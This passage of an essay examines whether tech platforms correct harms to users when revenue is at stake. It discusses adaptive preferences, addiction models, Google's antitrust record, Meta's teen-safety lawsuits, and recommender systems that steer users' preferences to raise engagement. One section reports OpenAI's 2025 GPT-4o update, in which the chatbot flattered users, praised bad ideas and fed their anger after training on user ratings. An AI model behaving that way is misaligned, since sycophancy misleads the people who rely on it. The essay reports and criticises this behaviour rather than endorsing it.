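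Chloe is better off by her later preferences, since she wants quarrels and gets them. The philosopher Jon Elster made the best-known case against this standard in *Sour Grapes* (1983), named after the fable of a fox who can't reach some grapes and decides they are sour. Elster calls this an adaptive preference, a desire that has adjusted to what is available. If satisfying wants is all that matters, keeping the grapes from the fox does him no harm. But Elster points out in the title chapter that the fox thinks the grapes are sour only because he is convinced he can't have them, so his opinion can hardly justify keeping them from him.

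In his preface to the 2016 edition of Jon Elster's *Sour Grapes*, Richard Holton separates two objections in Elster's argument against judging choices by whether they satisfy people's desires. The first is that if desires adapt without limit, any choice will satisfy them, so the standard can't tell us what to do. The second is that the fox who stops wanting the grapes he can't reach would still have been better off with them. The first objection is a serious problem for a platform that judges rankings by how satisfied its long-standing users are, because any ranking would pass if it had enough time to change those users' tastes.

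Elster's fable fits only part of Chloe's story. She may have stopped wanting her friends' news because the feed stopped showing it, as the fox stopped wanting the grapes he couldn't reach. But she also acquired a taste for quarrels by watching them. That is closer to addiction, which Elster treats separately.

The third standard is whether Chloe would endorse her new taste on reflection. Suppose she sees how her feed has changed and compares what she wants now with what she wanted a year ago. The change was for the worse if she wishes she still cared about her friends, but not if she says they had drifted apart anyway and she enjoys a good argument. *In defense of adaptive preferences* (2009) similarly argues that many adaptive preferences are fully rational and that the person's own appraisal separates the good ones from the bad.

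Of the three standards, only this one lets us approve of the jazz fan and still allow for a fox who regrets his change of mind. Its weakness is that the influence that changed what people want may also have shaped the values they use when they reflect. *Autonomy and adaptive preferences* (Colburn, 2011) discusses the philosopher Marilyn Friedman's example of a woman who has grown up believing that she should obey her husband. She doesn't want to wash the dishes, and she disapproves of herself for not wanting to. Reflective endorsement seems to favour her obedience, although her reluctance may be more autonomous. Similarly, if Chloe has spent a year reading people who admire a good put-down, she may approve of her new taste for that reason.

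Colburn therefore looks at how the preference arose. He argues that adaptation undermines autonomy when the influence is covert, that is, when the person is necessarily unaware of what explains the preference. Deliberate character planning, such as a Buddhist's effort to want less, is not covert. Chloe is a borderline case because nobody told her that the ranking was changing her tastes, but she could find out and still like quarrels just as much.

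An item-level survey doesn't apply the third standard. It measures whether Chloe thinks a quarrel was worth her time, and she can truthfully say it was even if she wishes she were someone who didn't think so.

### Why a longer horizon can favour the habit

The usual remedy for short-sighted optimization is to judge changes over a longer period. This helps when a change annoys people, as it did with Ana. It can make the problem worse when using a product makes people want more of it.

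Becker and Murphy (1988), in *A Theory of Rational Addiction*, describe the consumer's side of this. In their model, past use builds up a stock, S, which fades over time:

change in S = current use − δ × S

δ is the rate at which the effects of past use wear off. The full model also lets people spend money to make them wear off faster or slower. A person is potentially addicted if using more now leads them to use more later, which can be true of music, work and religion as well as cigarettes. The addiction is harmful if a larger stock makes the person worse off. In that case, the same amount of use also becomes less satisfying, which is known as tolerance.

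In this theory, Chloe's preferences about every possible combination of past and present use have never changed, and only her stock has grown. That would make "degraded preferences" the wrong description, but it wouldn't show that she is better off, because a large stock of a harmful good lowers her well-being. Becker and Murphy also assume that people foresee the consequences and plan for them, which is hard to reconcile with Ben's regret.

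They don't model the firm, but a small invented example shows what their account implies for one. A feed of friends' news gets 50 minutes of use a day from each user. A feed of quarrels is less appealing at first, but watching it builds a habit:

minutes per day = 45 + 0.02 × S

Each week S loses a tenth of its value and gains that week's average daily minutes, starting from zero.

| Week | Friends' news | Quarrels |
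|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 45.0 |
| 2 | 50 | 45.9 |
| 9 | 50 | 50.5 |
| 26 | 50 | 54.9 |
| Eventually | 50 | 56.3 |

In a two-week test, quarrels do 9% worse than friends' news, so the firm keeps the friends' news. If the firm runs the test for longer, the quarrels pull ahead in week 9, make up their early losses by week 18 and end up 12.5% higher. The firm would then choose the quarrels, which users have come to read out of habit.

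Like YouTube's demotion of tabloid videos and Facebook's notification filter, the quarrels have an early loss followed by a later gain. YouTube and Facebook were removing tempting material, so a growing habit is unlikely to explain their gains. But a shift from loss to gain doesn't by itself show that a change was good for users.

If the habit effect in the example were 0.10 instead of 0.02, each week's viewing would add to the habit at least as fast as the old habit faded. Use would then keep growing until the person ran out of free time. Becker and Murphy regard such unstable points as central to addiction, because people just above one drift towards heavy use and people just below it drift towards none. They also conclude that strong addictions end abruptly, when people go "cold turkey". A company that tracks retention might therefore get little warning before its heaviest users quit.

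Ichihashi and Kim (2022), in *Addictive Platforms*, add the firm's side. In their model, a platform chooses how addictive to make its service. More addictiveness lowers the benefit of joining but increases the benefit of each further minute for people who have joined. One interpretation they offer is habit formation, in which the user's benefit depends on

current attention − d × past attention

where d is the addictiveness. The more time people spent before, the more they now need for the same benefit.

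In the paper's example, the user's benefit is 1 − e^(−(a − d)), where a is the user's attention, and the user's cost is 0.5a. If d is 0, the user spends 0.69 units of attention and has a net benefit of 0.15. A platform with no competitors raises d to about 0.31. The user then spends 1.00 unit, or 44% more, and has no net benefit. As in Kleinberg and colleagues' model, the platform stops raising d just before the user would stay away.

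That limit depends on people recognising how addictive a platform is before they join. Ichihashi and Kim assume that a far-sighted self decides whether to join and that short-sighted selves decide how long to stay. They say the model suits people who recognise addictive features and might avoid a platform because of them. Someone like Chloe, who joined before the feed changed and didn't expect her tastes to change with it, never decided whether to join a platform with the new feed. The model also largely leaves out how habits develop over time, so it doesn't show that a more patient firm would make its platform more addictive. That conclusion comes from combining the model's account of the firm with Becker and Murphy's account of the user.

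Competition between platforms doesn't necessarily help users. In the model, if people already spend all the time they have on these services, they are better off with a monopoly, because a single platform gains nothing by being addictive, while two rivals each try to take the other's share of that time. If people have time to spare, competition tends to reduce addictiveness, because users can refuse to join the worse service and still use the other. *Algorithmic Content Selection and the Impact of User Disengagement* (2024) also gives an example in which Instagram's best policy becomes more addictive when its competitors' content does.

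### Measuring and penalizing shifts in preference

If the firm can't see Chloe's change in its usual figures, it could try to estimate the change directly. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, propose doing this before a new ranking goes live:

1. Train a model on records of what people saw and what they chose, so that it predicts how their preferences move in response to what they see.
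2. Use the model to simulate how the same people's preferences would develop under the new ranking.
3. Compare the result with "safe shifts", meaning changes that the designers have some reason to trust.
4. Penalize the ranking during training if it moves people far from those.

They suggest two baselines for safe shifts, the person's initial preferences and the "natural" shift. They approximate the natural shift by the preferences the person would develop if the system recommended items at random. Suppose Chloe valued a quarrel at 0.2 when she joined, values one at 0.9 now, and would have valued one at 0.3 after a year of random posts. An ordinary engagement objective counts only the 0.9, while the penalized objective adds all three scores.

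Carroll and colleagues tested the method on simulated users. These users made more predictable choices when they had certain tastes, so a system could raise engagement by steering them towards those tastes. The table shows total scores over ten rounds of recommendations.

| What the system maximized | Value by current preferences | Value by initial preferences | Value by natural preferences | Sum |
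|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate engagement | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.7 |
| Long-term engagement | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.3 |
| Long-term total of all three scores | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.1 |

The system that maximized long-term engagement achieved the most engagement, but its value to users, judged by their initial preferences, was slightly below zero. The penalized system was trained on the sum in the last column, so its high score there is expected. Carroll and colleagues describe its engagement as "slightly lower", but 5.28 is 30% less than 7.49. When they trained both systems on the learned model of users, which is all a real platform would have, the gap was 14%. Either loss would be large for a firm that makes money from engagement, and its retention figures would give it no reason to accept one.

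The experiment shows that the method can work, but it doesn't show that real platforms shift preferences this way. The researchers deliberately built the incentive into the simulation, and they acknowledge that real people's preferences change in more complicated ways. The learned model also estimated the long-term engagement system's sum at 8.9, when the true figure was 6.3. The model still ranked the penalized system higher, but it made the long-term engagement system look less harmful than it was.

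To use the method, a platform would need records of what it showed people and what they chose. It already has such records, but they should come from many different rankings, because a model trained on one ranking may not predict the effects of another. The platform would also need a model of how choices depend on preferences, because it can't observe preferences directly.

The baselines are harder to justify. A ranking designed only to match people's initial preferences would work against every change, including the jazz fan's. Random recommendations aren't neutral either, because they reflect what people post, and people post what the current ranking rewards. Neither baseline shows what users would endorse on reflection. To learn that, a platform would have to survey the same people from the time they joined, and ask what they would like to want as well as what they liked.

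Google's study of ads blindness offers a simpler way to look for such changes. Carroll and colleagues cite it as evidence that what a system shows people can change how they behave. To use Google's method, a social network could randomly assign new members to one of two rankings for a year, one showing more quarrels than the other, and then show everyone the same mixture of friends' news and quarrels. If the group that had seen more quarrels chose them more often, the ranking would have changed what people choose. The platform would still have to ask members whether they were glad of the change.

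Google acted on its result because people had learned to click less, which cost it money. If bad ads had taught people to click more, the same experiment would have detected the change just as well, but a measure based on long-run revenue would have counted it as a gain, as it would Chloe's change.

Nobody knows how many people are like Chloe. Carroll and colleagues wrote in 2022 that no one had yet measured how much undesirable influence on preferences occurs in practice. The experiment on toxic posts and the 2020 experiments with time-ordered feeds don't settle the question, because they were all shorter than Chloe's year and none tested whether people's tastes in posts had changed.

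## What firms did when revenue and user value parted

Nobody can expect a platform to correct a change like Chloe's if the change doesn't appear in any of its figures. But US lawsuits have made public what Google and Meta knew about more visible problems and what they did next. These cases test the third premise of the self-interest argument, that correcting a harm is profitable.

Suppose a platform earns $100 million a month, and removing a harmful feature lowers its revenue by $2 million a month for six months because people use the product less. After that, the platform earns an extra $0.5 million a month from users who would otherwise have left. The fix has cost $12 million by the end of month six and breaks even in month 30.

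An owner who looks three years ahead should make the change. A company that has promised investors a good year may refuse because of the $9 million loss, and a manager whose bonus depends on the next two quarters may refuse even if the owners are patient. If unhappy users have nowhere better to go, the later gain might be only $0.1 million a month, and the change would take more than ten years to pay for itself. A firm is therefore most likely to make the change when its users can leave, it plans years ahead, and it rewards its teams for long-run results.

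### Worse search results at a small cost to Google

In August 2024, Judge Amit Mehta of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia ruled in *United States v. Google LLC* that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly in search. Google handled nearly 90% of American searches, and in 2021 it paid more than $26 billion to browser developers, phone makers and wireless carriers that made it their default search engine. The ruling describes a 2020 internal study in which Google deliberately made its search results worse.

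For about three months, Google tested the effect of worse search results by weakening large components of its ranking system, such as the one that handles synonyms. The test lowered quality by one point on IS, an internal score that relies on human raters. Removing Wikipedia from Google's index would lower the score by about half a point. Global search revenue was only 0.66 to 0.99% lower during the test. Judge Mehta concluded that Google could make its results much worse without "a significant loss of revenues".

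Later in the ruling he wrote that Google "would not lose search revenue" if it significantly reduced quality, a stronger claim that the study doesn't support. Google's annual search advertising revenue was over $146 billion in 2021, so a loss of 0.66 to 0.99% would be roughly $1 billion to $1.5 billion a year. That is a small share of the total, but still a good reason not to make search worse unless doing so saves or earns more than that elsewhere.

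The long-run loss could be larger. Pandu Nayak, a Google search executive, testified that the relationship might not stay linear, and that much worse results might drive away a lot more traffic. Three months is also a short time for people to change a habit, and Pandora's listeners took over a year to respond fully to ads. Revenue may also understate the harm to users. When a bug ruined Bing's results, people searched more and clicked on more ads, and similar behavior may have hidden some of Google's loss.

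Mehta treated the study as direct evidence of monopoly power, since a firm with strong rivals would worry about losing customers. Google had also acknowledged that it doesn't consider whether users will go to other specific search providers when it changes its search engine, though it said in the same document that it knew people would look elsewhere if it failed to meet their needs. But Mehta called the direct evidence limited and relied mainly on Google's market share and the difficulty of starting a rival.

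Google replied in its post-trial brief that its search quality had "continuously improved" over 25 years and that it set annual goals for raising its IS score, as quoted in Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Court Document Says Search Quality Continues To Improve* (2024). Mehta himself called Google the industry's highest-quality search engine. The study shows that Google could have let search get somewhat worse at little cost, but it doesn't show that Google did so.

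In at least one case, a comparison with Bing prompted Google to improve, even though Bing had only a small share of the market. In 2017 Google found that for certain popular searches, its results page took more than three seconds to load a quarter of the time. Bing's first result arrived sooner 98% of the time, by about 0.3 seconds. Google started a project to reduce the delay, and Nayak testified that it succeeded.

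Google's response to users' privacy wishes was less clear-cut. In one survey, 74% of users wanted Google to store their data for less than a year, and 49% wanted a month or less. Google chose 18 months. A Google witness said the company wanted more than a year of data to capture seasonal patterns, but that 13 months "felt like a really weird number". Mehta didn't count Google's approach to privacy as proof of monopoly power, because more data can improve search results and users may accept less privacy in return.

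The think tank ICLE's *A Critical Analysis of the Google Search Antitrust Decision* argues that Mehta should have required proof that Google's default deals, rather than Bing's lower quality, kept Bing's share small. If Google is simply much better, it could lose a point of quality and still be most people's first choice. But Mehta found that Bing's results were about as good as Google's on desktop computers, so quality alone can't easily explain why so few people switch. Both explanations have a similar implication for the self-interest argument, because a firm with a large lead, whether from quality or default deals, can let its product get worse for some time before many users leave.

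The remedies in *United States v. Google LLC* were meant to help rivals compete. In September 2025, Mehta (2025) barred Google from making exclusive distribution deals and ordered it to share some of its search index and user-interaction data with qualified competitors, under a six-year judgment. He refused to make Google sell its Chrome browser, stop paying for default placement or show users a menu of search engines.

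He also saw new competition from chatbots such as ChatGPT. Tens of millions of people were asking them questions they would previously have typed into a search engine, and an Apple executive testified that Google searches in Safari had fallen for the first time in 22 years. The court's final judgment in December 2025 applied the terms to chatbots whose main functions include answering questions on a wide range of topics, and required competitors who receive Google's data to show every year that they still qualify (U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, *United States v. Google LLC*, 2025). If these measures give users better alternatives, another one-point fall in quality should cost Google more than the first one did.

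### The search team and the revenue forecast

Emails from the same trial show that on 5 February 2019, Google's ads executives declared a "code yellow", an internal emergency, because search revenue was likely to end the quarter well below plan. Fisher and Dischler (2019), in *CONFIDENTIAL*, give three causes: searches were growing much more slowly than forecast, some revenue launches were running late, and some groups of advertisers were spending less. Google asked its search and Chrome teams to investigate the shortfall in searches. The emergency would end only after revenue had met the forecast for at least a week and the ads team was on track with its launches. That took seven weeks, according to Pixel Envy's *Google Revenue Emergency Blurred Line Between Search, Ads*.

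That same week, the people who ran search were arguing about a proposed company goal of raising commercial searches by 2% in 2019. In the email thread *Getting ridiculous* (Gomes, Fox and Thakur, 2019), Shashi Thakur compared search to a shopping mall. Each store is something the user wants to get done, each product they look at is a search, and each purchase is a click on an ad. Google wanted people to return often, but it was also trying to make each store visit efficient, so shoppers would look at fewer products. Thakur argued that greater efficiency would reduce searches at first and increase them later, as people found more uses for Google.

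Suppose someone looks up 10 things a month and needs 3 searches for each, or 30 searches in total. If Google improves its results so that 2.7 searches are enough, the total immediately drops to 27. This person would then have to look up about 11.1 things a month to get back to 30 searches, and about 11.3 to meet the 2% target. If that increase takes two years, a team with a one-year target will miss it because it improved the product.

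Thakur therefore proposed promising growth by 2021 instead. Within hours, the company had dropped the number from its published goals because a colleague feared a leak would raise investors' expectations. Nick Fox asked why the team had moved away from the 2% goal. When Thakur suggested keeping the 2021 target as an internal goal, Fox replied that a goal three years away would look as if the team wasn't taking the matter seriously.

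Fox also explained how Google's organisation built in the conflict. He compared Google to a factory whose revenue was price times quantity, with the ads team responsible for price and the search team for quantity. The ads team felt that it was doing its part and the search team was not. Fox thought the search team's approach was right, and wrote that the ads team's methods had produced strong revenue growth but also "2.5 screens of ads on mobile queries". It is unclear how common such pages were, but Google had halved its mobile ad load several years earlier on the basis of long-run experiments.

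Ben Gomes, Google's head of search, wrote on 6 February that "we are getting too close to the money". He was willing to help find out why searches were growing slowly, but not to help with lost revenue, and he said Google needed to keep its users for the long run. In another email, quoted in Search Engine Land's *Ex-Google Search head worried his team was too involved with ads*, he wrote that Google could easily increase the number of searches in ways that hurt users, such as turning off spelling correction. He later testified that he was describing "things we would never do". Bing's bug had already increased searches while making the service worse for users.

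Google did look for other ways to increase searches. Search Engine Journal quotes an internal email about two changes to Chrome's suggestions that raised the number of searches. The email also covers planned experiments that would move search suggestions towards the top of the list under the address bar. This would help people who wanted to search and annoy people trying to reopen a page they had visited, and a count of searches wouldn't separate the two effects.

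Pixel Envy cautions that cooperation between the ads and search teams is not necessarily nefarious, since people who want to buy something may welcome better shopping results. The emails show that a weak quarter put pressure on people who took a long-term view and that some of them resisted, but not that Google made its results worse to meet the forecast.

### Like counts and the power of a default

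Meta's documents concern a different obstacle. A team can launch a fix that makes little difference. In 2019 Instagram began a test, called Project Daisy, that hid the number of likes on posts. Instagram's head, Adam Mosseri, said at the time that the idea was to "depressurize Instagram", mainly for young people.

The results of hiding like counts were mixed. According to *Youth Online Harms and Project Daisy* (2023), a case study from Harvard's Shorenstein Center, hiding the counts made likes less important to teenagers and had positive effects on their well-being, but people found it harder to tell which posts were popular. Cunningham and colleagues cite an internal Instagram study in which hiding likes reduced reports of negative social comparison by 2% and had no effect on general well-being. In May 2021, Instagram left the counts visible by default and gave everyone the option to hide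 them. The company said that removing likes had not meaningfully reduced the pressure on young people or anyone else, according to Platformer's *What Instagram really learned from hiding like counts*.

An internal Meta document from 2021, which Massachusetts quoted in a lawsuit, shows how much the default setting affected whether people hid their like counts. When people had to choose to hide them, 0.72% did. When Meta hid the counts by default and let people restore them, 35% left them hidden.

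Neither figure shows what users really wanted. The second is almost 50 times the first, so most of the people who kept the counts hidden would not have looked for the setting. But nearly two-thirds of users turned the counts back on, probably because they liked having them. Leaving the counts visible was defensible for the average adult, though it is harder to defend for teenagers if the case study is right about their well-being.

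An optional setting also protects a team's figures. Suppose, for the sake of illustration, that hiding like counts makes a person use Instagram 2% less. If 0.72% of people hide them, total use falls by about 0.014%, which few experiments could detect. If 35% do, it falls by 0.7%, and someone will have to explain the loss. Any benefit to users shrinks in the same proportion. A team that earns credit for launching safety features gets the same credit either way, so it has every reason to prefer the version that hardly anyone uses. (How much revenue hidden like counts would have cost Meta is unclear, so this may not have been its motive.)

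Meta's tools for limiting use followed the same pattern. According to internal documents described by the Australian broadcaster SBS, the adoption rate was 1.8% for "Take a Break", which lets people set reminders to stop scrolling, and 8.7% for "Quiet Mode", which silences late-night notifications. A director of product design at Instagram testified that the company "knew adoption rates would be lower" if the tools were off by default. Cunningham and colleagues cite other Meta documents, from 2022, reporting that young users rarely changed their settings and described changing notification settings as "overwhelming".

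In late 2024 Meta turned the break reminders on for all teenagers, and Mosseri later testified that this made the low uptake "entirely moot". A lawyer for Colorado replied that the states had already sued by then (Michigan Public, 2026). The timing doesn't prove that the lawsuit caused the change, but Meta could have fixed the problem sooner if it had treated low uptake as a failure of the feature.

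### The suits over harm to young users

The states' case was one of thousands accusing social media companies of harming young people. So far, these cases have led to a few findings and a very large settlement with no finding. Many of the allegations have not yet been tested in court.

| Case | Outcome in 2026 | What the court or jury found |
|---|---|---|
| New Mexico against Meta, jury trial | $375 million in penalties | Meta made false or misleading statements and took unfair advantage of children's inexperience |
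| A young woman against Meta and YouTube, Los Angeles | $6 million in damages | Both companies were negligent in designing their platforms and failed to warn users |
| New Mexico against Meta, ruling by a judge | $567 million and changes to the apps | Meta contributed to a youth mental health crisis |
| 47 states against Meta, Oakland | Settlement of up to $17 billion | Nothing, because the trial ended before a verdict |

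The two jury verdicts came a day apart in March. In New Mexico, Meta's lawyer made the simplest form of the self-interest argument, telling the jury that the company invests in safety partly because "it is good for business". The jurors sided with the state (WXXI News, *New Mexico jury says Meta harms children's mental health and safety*, 2026). They had to decide only whether Meta had broken the state's consumer protection law, not whether safety is good for business in general.

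The Los Angeles verdict was the first time a jury found social media apps to be defective products because of their design, according to KIOS's *Jury finds Meta and Google negligent in social media harms trial* (2026). Jurors assigned 70% of the responsibility to Meta and 30% to YouTube. They were not unanimous. TikTok and Snap had settled with the plaintiff before the trial, according to CBS News' *Meta and YouTube found liable on all charges*, so the jury made no finding about either. Meta and Google said they would appeal, and Meta said it would also appeal both New Mexico decisions. The Los Angeles verdict concerned one person's injuries, so it doesn't measure how the apps affect the average teenager.

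The states' trial against Meta began in Oakland in August. The states alleged that Meta had designed features to addict children, hidden the risks from the public and illegally collected data from children under 13. They had also accused Meta of misrepresenting why it hadn't hidden like counts by default for young users, in a 2023 complaint reposted by a HackerNoon contributor as *Facebook and Instagram's Utilization of Dopamine-Driven Features to Foster User Engagement* (metaeatsbrains, 2023). Arturo Béjar, a former Meta engineering director, testified that the company had consistently put profit ahead of safety. He said Meta makes no money from people who step away from its products (Ortutay, 2026, *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial*).

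Meta settled about a week into the trial, before Zuckerberg was due to testify. It admitted no wrongdoing, and the deal needed court approval, according to ABC Audio's *Meta settles with states in landmark social media addiction case* (2026). Florida and New Mexico did not join. Some reports give a total of about $18 billion because Meta reached a separate agreement with Texas, according to AEI's *Meta’s Multistate Settlement over Alleged Harm to Minors and Deception* (2026).

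The terms reverse several of the choices that Meta had left to teenagers. NPR's *Meta, states agree to $17 billion settlement in child safety trial* (2026) lists the main ones for users under 18:

- a default limit of two hours a day and a block from midnight to 6 a.m., which only a parent can lift
- no notifications at night or during school hours by default
- no display of the number of likes on their posts
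- the option of a feed that isn't personalized

Five years after leaving like counts visible by default, Instagram agreed to hide them for young users, the group Project Daisy was mainly supposed to help. Meta has a year to introduce the settlement's changes, and an independent auditor will monitor the company, according to Boston 25 News' *Meta $17B settlement targets youth social media use*.

The money alone might not have changed Meta's calculations. Spread over ten years, $17 billion is $1.7 billion a year, or about 0.85% of Meta's 2025 revenue of $201 billion. But the settlement spared Meta a verdict, and Meta had said in a court filing that penalties could reach $1.4 trillion, though legal experts thought that figure very unlikely. The time limits may also reduce ad revenue, since Meta can't show ads to a teenager who has reached the limit.

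Part of the deal complicates the idea that competition makes firms correct harms. The Korea Times reported in *Meta reaches $17 bil. settlement with states in landmark trial* (2026) that Meta will pay about 30% of the money only if YouTube and TikTok adopt similar safety features and together pay a matching sum. If YouTube, TikTok and Snap agree to similar steps, the daily limit for teenagers on Meta's apps drops from two hours to one. NPR called the payment terms an apparent attempt to limit Meta's competitive disadvantage if rivals don't join.

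This makes sense if teenagers who reach their limit on Instagram open TikTok instead. Competition helps users when they want to avoid something, such as slow search results, but it can work against them when a harmful feature holds their attention, because the first firm to remove it loses their time to the others. In the browser-extension experiment, people who saw fewer toxic posts spent more time on other sites. Massachusetts is still suing TikTok, and a ruling against the company could put more pressure on it to adopt the same limits.

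### A chatbot update that users preferred

OpenAI, whose chatbot ChatGPT earns money mainly from subscriptions, corrected its product much faster. On 25 April 2025, the company finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. Users soon complained that the updated model flattered them, praising bad ideas and encouraging their anger or doubts. OpenAI began to withdraw the update on 28 April.

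In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI explained how this had happened. Among other changes to its training, it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. People sometimes prefer answers that agree with them, and OpenAI believed the new reward had weakened an existing one that limited flattery. The update did well in the company's standard evaluations, and a small A/B test suggested that users liked it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for flattery and released the update anyway, which it later called the wrong decision.

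Later reporting put more emphasis on return visits. In *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality* (2025), Kashmir Hill and Jennifer Valentino-DeVries of The New York Times reported, citing employees, that OpenAI had tested several versions of the update. Users preferred the winning version's answers and were more likely to return to it daily. Staff responsible for the model's tone had warned that it was too eager to validate people.

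If that account is right, the update did well on return visits, which are supposed to be a better test than clicks. A firm that judged it by return visits would have kept it, at least at first. The update might eventually have lost users as they tired of the praise or acted on bad advice, but OpenAI withdrew it too soon for anyone to find out. The complaints worked because people could easily recognise and share this kind of flattery, so a milder version that pleased users without embarrassing them might have stayed.

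OpenAI said afterwards that it would treat problems with a model's behaviour as a reason to block a release, even when the metrics looked good. But a firm can correct one harmful update and still face the same pressure with the next. Hill and Valentino-DeVries also reported that in October 2025, the head of ChatGPT told staff that a newer, safer version wasn't connecting with users, and that the company was aiming to raise daily active users by 5% by the end of the year.

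### What prompted the corrections

Firms have given up short-term gains many times, for different reasons.

| Main prompt | What the firm did | What it gave up |
|---|---|---|
| Its own long experiments | Google cut mobile ads, YouTube demoted tabloid videos, and Facebook filtered notifications | Revenue or use in the short run, with little or no lasting loss |
| Comparison with a rival | Google made its results load faster | Engineers' time |
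| Advertisers and public criticism | YouTube revised its viewing metrics and demoted borderline videos | Some viewing by people who liked those videos |
| Users' complaints and the press | OpenAI withdrew its GPT-4o update | A version that had done well in user tests |
| Lawsuits | Meta agreed to new limits for teenagers | Up to $17 billion, and probably some use |

Some corrections fit more than one row. Praise from policy makers, the press and academics helped persuade Meta to offer hidden like counts on Instagram, according to *Youth Online Harms and Project Daisy*. Meta dropped the feature on Facebook, where teenagers had responded similarly but made up a much smaller share of users.

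The corrections in the first row are the best evidence for the third premise. Each firm accepted an early loss that later shrank or turned into a gain, so large platforms can be patient when their data indicate a return. The corrections provide little evidence of what platforms do when the data indicate a lasting loss, because none of these firms had to accept one.

Firms that accepted a more lasting cost were mostly under outside pressure. The clearest example is Meta's limits for teenagers, which it agreed to in the middle of a trial. Facebook's 2018 ranking change, which Zuckerberg expected to reduce the time people spent on the site, is the best counterexample if he meant what he said about well-being. But Facebook would also have had a commercial reason to favour conversations if it feared that its users were posting less.

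These cases can't show how often each kind of pressure works. Firms tend to publish experiments in which accepting a short-term loss led to a long-term gain, while lawsuits expose the documents that make firms look worst. An engineer's decision to launch or quietly reject a profitable but manipulative notification leaves no public record.

Meta and OpenAI were slow to act even though they had evidence of a problem. Meta knew that almost nobody hid their like counts or used its break reminders, and OpenAI's testers had said that something was wrong before the update went out. In both cases, people outside the company made the problem harder to ignore.
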